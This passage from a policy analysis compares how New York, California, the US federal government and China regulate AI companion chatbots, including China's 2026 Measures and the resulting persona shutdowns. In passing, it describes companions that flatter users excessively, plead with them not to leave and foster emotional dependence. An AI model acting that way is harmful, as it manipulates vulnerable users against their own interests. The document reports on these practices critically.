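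While California's bill was in committee, business groups similarly objected that a June draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was subjective. The final text instead bans excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". Applying that phrase still requires judgment, but it would clearly let a chatbot say "Good start". New York's attorney general could adopt a similar test by regulation, without returning to the legislature.

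### Isolated teenagers

Some teenagers will lose a source of help they value, and some of them presumably have nobody else to ask. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

A gay 15-year-old in New York with a hostile family might ask a chatbot at night whether his feelings are normal. The law bars unprompted remarks about emotions but permits direct responses, so the chatbot may answer. It may not tell him that it is proud of him, claim to be his friend or use what he confided the night before. He can still get information, but he loses a confidant. Supporters of the law would say that such a confidant is dangerous, since the companions in the lawsuits also offered sympathy and remembered what users told them. No experimental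 trial has tested whether these confidants do teenagers more good than harm.

The memory clause could do harm even if its supporters are right. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been hurting herself, the chatbot would not be allowed to use that on Wednesday to respond more carefully to an ambiguous remark. Adam's Law avoids this by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its memory limits, and New York should do the same.

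Parental alerts raise a similar difficulty for children who fear their parents. Lecher reports that operators in California will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute doesn't always require this. When a threat is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a linked parent, unless that could put the child at risk of serious harm, or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline.

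Minors might lose the most if companies decide not to serve them. In California, an operator that excludes minors has to check ages and publish how it does so, but avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. Many small operators will find that cheaper. Teenagers would then use either general assistants, which have larger safety teams, or unregulated apps with no safety teams. Regulators should measure which they switch to before other states copy the law.

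### The federal position

No federal statute deals specifically with AI companions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to describe how they make money from engagement, design and approve characters, test for harm to children, and use what people tell their companions. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The inquiry imposes no new rules on the companies, but their responses could help show whether operators knew that their companions pleaded with users, a question the farewell study left open.

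The best known of several bills introduced in Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require companies to verify users' ages and bar them from offering AI companions to minors. This is simpler than New York's law, but it would take companions away from teenagers who use them safely. Levy reports that Congress had done little to regulate AI by the time New York acted. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

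Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking advisers to draft a bill that would override them. The order cannot repeal state laws, so they stand unless a court or Congress overturns them.

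The order also says that the proposed bill should not override state laws protecting children. Adam's Law and S9051B would therefore probably survive such a bill, at least as they apply to minors. Congress could more easily override state rules that protect adults, such as Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human and the notices New York requires every three hours.

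## China's rule against emotional dependence

Chinese law forbids companies from inducing emotional dependence on a chatbot in users of any age. No American state has a comparable rule for adults. The ban is part of the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with four other agencies on April 10, 2026. The measures took effect on July 15. That day Doubao and Qwen, the two most popular AI apps in China, switched off the personas their users had built, and some foreign headlines wrongly suggested that China had banned AI companions.

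China has long restricted how much time minors spend on video games. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the Measures as the first use of those anti-addiction methods on AI, and notes that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. But the government also promotes AI companions. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* quotes a researcher at a state institute who points out that national AI policy calls for faster development of companion apps. Article 6 of the Measures encourages companies to expand companionship for older people.

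### Which chatbots the Measures cover

Article 2 of the Measures covers services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public "sustained emotional interaction", such as care, companionship or support. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve such interaction. A general assistant is therefore covered only if it offers this kind of interaction.

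The text does not define when that happens. While the Measures were still a draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who takes part in drafting China's technical standards, proposed counting an exchange as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the chatbot actively recognizes the user's emotions, changes its replies based on what it recognizes, and writes in a structured empathetic style. If a student asks for help with an essay and adds that she is exhausted, a chatbot that detects this and shortens its answer meets the first two criteria without offering any sympathy. The CAC later added the word "sustained", which should exclude a single reply like that one but does not establish how many replies are enough.

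Supporting standards could settle this, but in July an official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute said they still needed work, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also find the definitions inadequate. They object that the Measures identify vulnerable users by a single criterion, and they would consider a user's mental condition as well.

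### Duties toward users of every age

Article 8 bans inducing dependence, but translators disagree about exactly what it forbids. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) lists three separate offenses: over-catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, "or" harming users' real relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins them with "and". In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, the operator panders to users, which makes them dependent, which in turn damages their relationships. On that reading, an operator could make someone dependent without breaking the clause if that person had no close relationships to damage, even though the rule ought to protect such users most.

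On either reading, the rule applies to the operator's conduct. It allows users to become attached to a companion and companies to offer one that people love. Article 10 also prohibits operators from making it an aim of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A regulator would probably need a company's internal records to prove such an aim.

Operators must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and must show a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, to anyone who shows signs of excessive dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user to watch the time. Article 18 applies this two-hour reminder to everyone, although Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) and Latham & Watkins describe it as being for users who seem dependent.

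Article 19 requires the operator to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by closing a window, by voice or by typing a keyword, and forbids it to obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. This would rule out "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the most effective plea in the farewell experiments. The protection depends on which words an app recognizes, because an app that responds only to "exit" could treat "I should get to bed" as more conversation.

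Operators must also collect each user's age and the name of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user is clearly in danger of suicide or is suffering a serious financial loss, the operator must intervene and notify that contact. A notification could save a life, but an adult whose emergency contact is an abusive husband may have good reason to hide how they feel. Unlike Adam's Law, Article 13 has no exception for contacts who might harm the user.

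### Minors and older people

Article 14 bars operators from offering virtual partners, virtual relatives or other simulated intimate relationships to anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent. Other humanlike services, such as an AI tutor that offers emotional support, require a parent's consent for children under 14. Operators must identify minors and switch them to a "minor mode" with reminders, time limits and parental controls.

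For older users, Article 15 requires guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather and what to wear, and thanks it. Because her questions are practical, the speaker may fall outside the Measures despite her daily habit.

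### Shutdowns, assessments and fines

An operator that closes a service must notify users in advance or, if it cannot, publish a notice promptly. Article 20 sets no minimum notice period. Users have the right to copy and delete their chat records.

Operators must carry out a safety assessment when they launch a humanlike service or feature, substantially change the technology, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They submit a report on the assessment to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews reports every year. App stores must check for the assessment and may refuse or remove an app that breaks the rules.

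Where existing laws set penalties, those apply. Otherwise, regulators warn the company and give it a deadline to comply. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If someone's life or health has been harmed, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most about $30,000). New York can seek nearly that maximum for a single violation.

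### What changed after the draft

The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and took comments for a month. The final text is stricter than the draft for minors and looser on several points that would have been expensive for companies.

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
| Dependence | Operators must assess how dependent users are, and may not aim to induce dependence | No express duty to assess, but inducing dependence joins the list of forbidden conduct |
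| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual partners and relatives banned |
| Older people | No imitation of a user's relatives | Ban removed |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | Operator intervenes and notifies a contact |
| Two hours of use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
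| Fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that the CAC would soften the training rule, because Chinese companies rely on users' conversations to improve their models. They also reported that another scholar, Jeremy Daum, objected to the human takeover because a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse.

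Geopolitechs objected to a clause in the draft that let parents have a minor's chat history deleted. It gave the example of a 16-year-old whose only outlet for years of stress had been an AI companion, and whose parent erased everything with one email. The final text omits that clause. It also drops the ban on imitating an older person's relatives, so an older widow may talk to a persona modeled on her late husband. The persona could comfort her, but a dishonest operator could also use it to exploit her.

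### The July shutdowns

Tencent removed the companion feature from its assistant Yuanbao on June 30. On July 4, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that user-built personas in their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, would stop working on July 15, according to TechNode (2026). Users had 11 days' notice, less than OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users in 2026.

Doubao let users read their old chats until October 15 and recommended taking screenshots or exporting the text. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reports that Qwen did not give users this time and that neither app let users take a character with them. Doubao directed its users to Maoxiang, ByteDance's app for chatting with personas. But the two apps do not share servers, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, and users doubted that a character moved there would be the same one.

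Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. In *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026), she said that she never got to say goodbye and cried for days. Other users uninstalled the apps, gave their chat histories to rival services or urged one another to call the authorities. The OECD recorded the shutdowns in a public database of AI incidents as *Chinese AI Companions Shut Down, Users Experience Emotional Distress* (2026).

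A woman surnamed Chen had used recordings of her former boyfriend's voice to build a persona of him, and had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that the chats became an addiction and made her cling to the past. The rule is meant for people like her, but after the shutdown she grieved, joined a users' protest group and paid for another copy of him on a different platform.

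The shutdowns also affected people who weren't emotionally attached to their characters. Tang, a user in Tianjin, had made characters to work out the plots of her stories. She tried Maoxiang but gave up, complaining of advertisements and of characters who broke character. The withdrawn features also included named tutors, according to the newsletter item *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*.

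### What China did not ban

The Measures let adults have virtual partners, and companies still sell them. The headline on Fu's report, which said Beijing had deleted AI boyfriends overnight, and the University of Technology Sydney's summary of the policy, "No more AI relationships" (UTS, 2026), are both wrong about adults. Maoxiang remains open, and several other apps gained users from Doubao and Qwen and began to check identities. MiniMax, whose Xingye is among the most popular companion apps, went public in Hong Kong in January, according to Business Standard. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fu that she doubted the rules would substantially derail the industry.

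The rule's stated concerns about addiction and suicide explain its contents better than the motive many Chinese users suspect, which is that the government wants women to give up AI boyfriends and have children. Officials do want more births, and the concern for "real interpersonal relationships" in Article 8 is consistent with that goal. But the rule forbids virtual partners to children and leaves them legal for adults, which is hard to reconcile with the suspected motive.

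Nobody has published how many people lost a persona. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June 2026 and Qwen had about 166 million in March, but these figures include people who never used a persona. The closest figure is from May 2024, when Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than eight million personas, though some people had made several and others probably made one and forgot it. Caixin Global (2025) reports 70.3 million active users of AI social apps in November 2025, but that figure does not cover personas inside general assistants. Fu's headline claim of "millions" of bereaved users is therefore possible but unproven.

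### The case for the rule

Chen Liang, dean of a school of AI law in Chongqing and a supporter of the Measures, expects them to move companies away from competing to maximize immersion and engagement. Li Zhengxin of Tsinghua University told Sixth Tone that an AI partner that always says what users want to hear can make them lonelier and less accepting of other people. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* argues that the United States should also treat dependence as a risk for people of all ages, since a product can cause harm through its design even if it never mentions suicide.

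The most cited evidence is a 2025 survey of over 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60% had used AI and more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to real people. If the second figure refers only to those who had used AI, it is about 12% of all the minors. The answer is alarming, but a 13-year-old may give it after a quarrel with a friend, and it does not show that AI caused the wish to avoid people. The survey supports caution toward minors much better than it supports a particular rule, and it provides no evidence about adults.

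The evidence on Chinese adults is mixed. A Tencent Research Institute survey of people aged 18 to 40 found that over 70% of users felt an emotional connection to AI companions, according to UTS. The respondents were probably unusually interested in AI companionship, since China Daily reports that 98% were willing to try it. Asia Times describes a 2025 study of Chinese companion users in which frequent use was associated with less loneliness and greater well-being. Frequent use was also associated with more dependence, but this did not cancel the benefits. If that is right, a regulator who reduced dependence by removing companions would also remove some of the benefits.

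### What critics say about loneliness

Phoebe Zhang, a reporter who has tried AI partners, argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (2026) that policymakers should support people who seek comfort instead of treating only the surface of the problem. She mentions a woman who said that other people called her melodramatic when she complained of her misfortunes and that only AI listened. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old in Chengdu, told Fu that AI had helped her when she moved there for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Rose Luqiu, a journalism scholar in Hong Kong, says AI companion apps give users a safer space to talk, something China often lacks.

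A rule for companies can be worthwhile without curing loneliness. The critics have a stronger case against the way the personas disappeared. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, wants platforms to let users mourn, save their memories and move their characters. Users can already get a copy of their chats under the Measures. A minimum notice period and a way to export a persona would have met most of her demands without weakening the protection against dependence.

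### Weak points

The safety assessment has eight headings, including crisis response, training data and time spent, but none for dependence, according to Just Security. The draft required operators to assess users' dependence and report how they did so. An operator can now file a complete assessment without knowing how many of its users have tried to quit and failed. Asking for that number would take little effort, and regulators could use it to compare apps.

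The fines are too small to deter a large company. For Doubao, the maximum fine of 200,000 yuan equals one yuan for every 1,900 monthly users. A breach that also violates China's data protection law can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, but inducing dependence does not by itself violate that law. The power to stop a service or remove it from app stores is a stronger deterrent, but using it would take the companion away from every user.

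Age checks are also easier to get around than one might expect, given China's national identity system. Many apps require a phone or identity number, but minors can register with an adult's. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the Measures took effect, the company only "may" require age verification. The app's minor mode offers four personas, all teachers or tutors, but a 15-year-old whom the app takes for an adult never sees it. Because ByteDance has sent people from a general assistant to an app full of characters, a child mistaken for an adult may find more virtual partners than before.

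The largest firms removed features that the rule allows for adults. They have not explained the choice in detail, but the incentives are fairly clear. Finding the virtual boyfriends among millions of user-written characters and keeping minors away from them is expensive, and the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" is vague enough to make any persona look risky. Without personas, a company can argue that its main assistant is only a tool and so avoid the extra duties, including the limit on training with sensitive chats, while its companion business continues in a separate app.

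The removal may not reduce dependence much, because people also confide in assistants that have no persona. China Daily interviewed Zhang Dian, a 23-year-old doctoral student in Beijing who uses AI for his studies and tells it about worries he has never shared with family or friends. He is happy to spend more than 10 hours a day with it. If the companies' distinction between tools and companions stands, the rule could protect him less than someone who chats with a vampire character on Maoxiang for half an hour.

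### Enforcement since July

No fine, suspension or formal summons under the Measures appears to have become public by early December 2026. Companies made the visible changes, the shutdowns and new identity checks, based on their own reading of the text. Regulators may be pressing companies in private, and provincial offices have had less than five months to review assessments.

Earlier actions against companion apps concerned sexual content. MiniMax withdrew its app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 over pornographic material, and in June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao over suggestive content that harmed minors. Officials can recognize such content by reading it, but to punish a company for inducing dependence in adults, they would have to decide how much affection is excessive and show that the company's design, not the user's circumstances,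 caused the dependence. Smaller apps kept their personas running after July 15, so the first case over dependence may well involve one of them.
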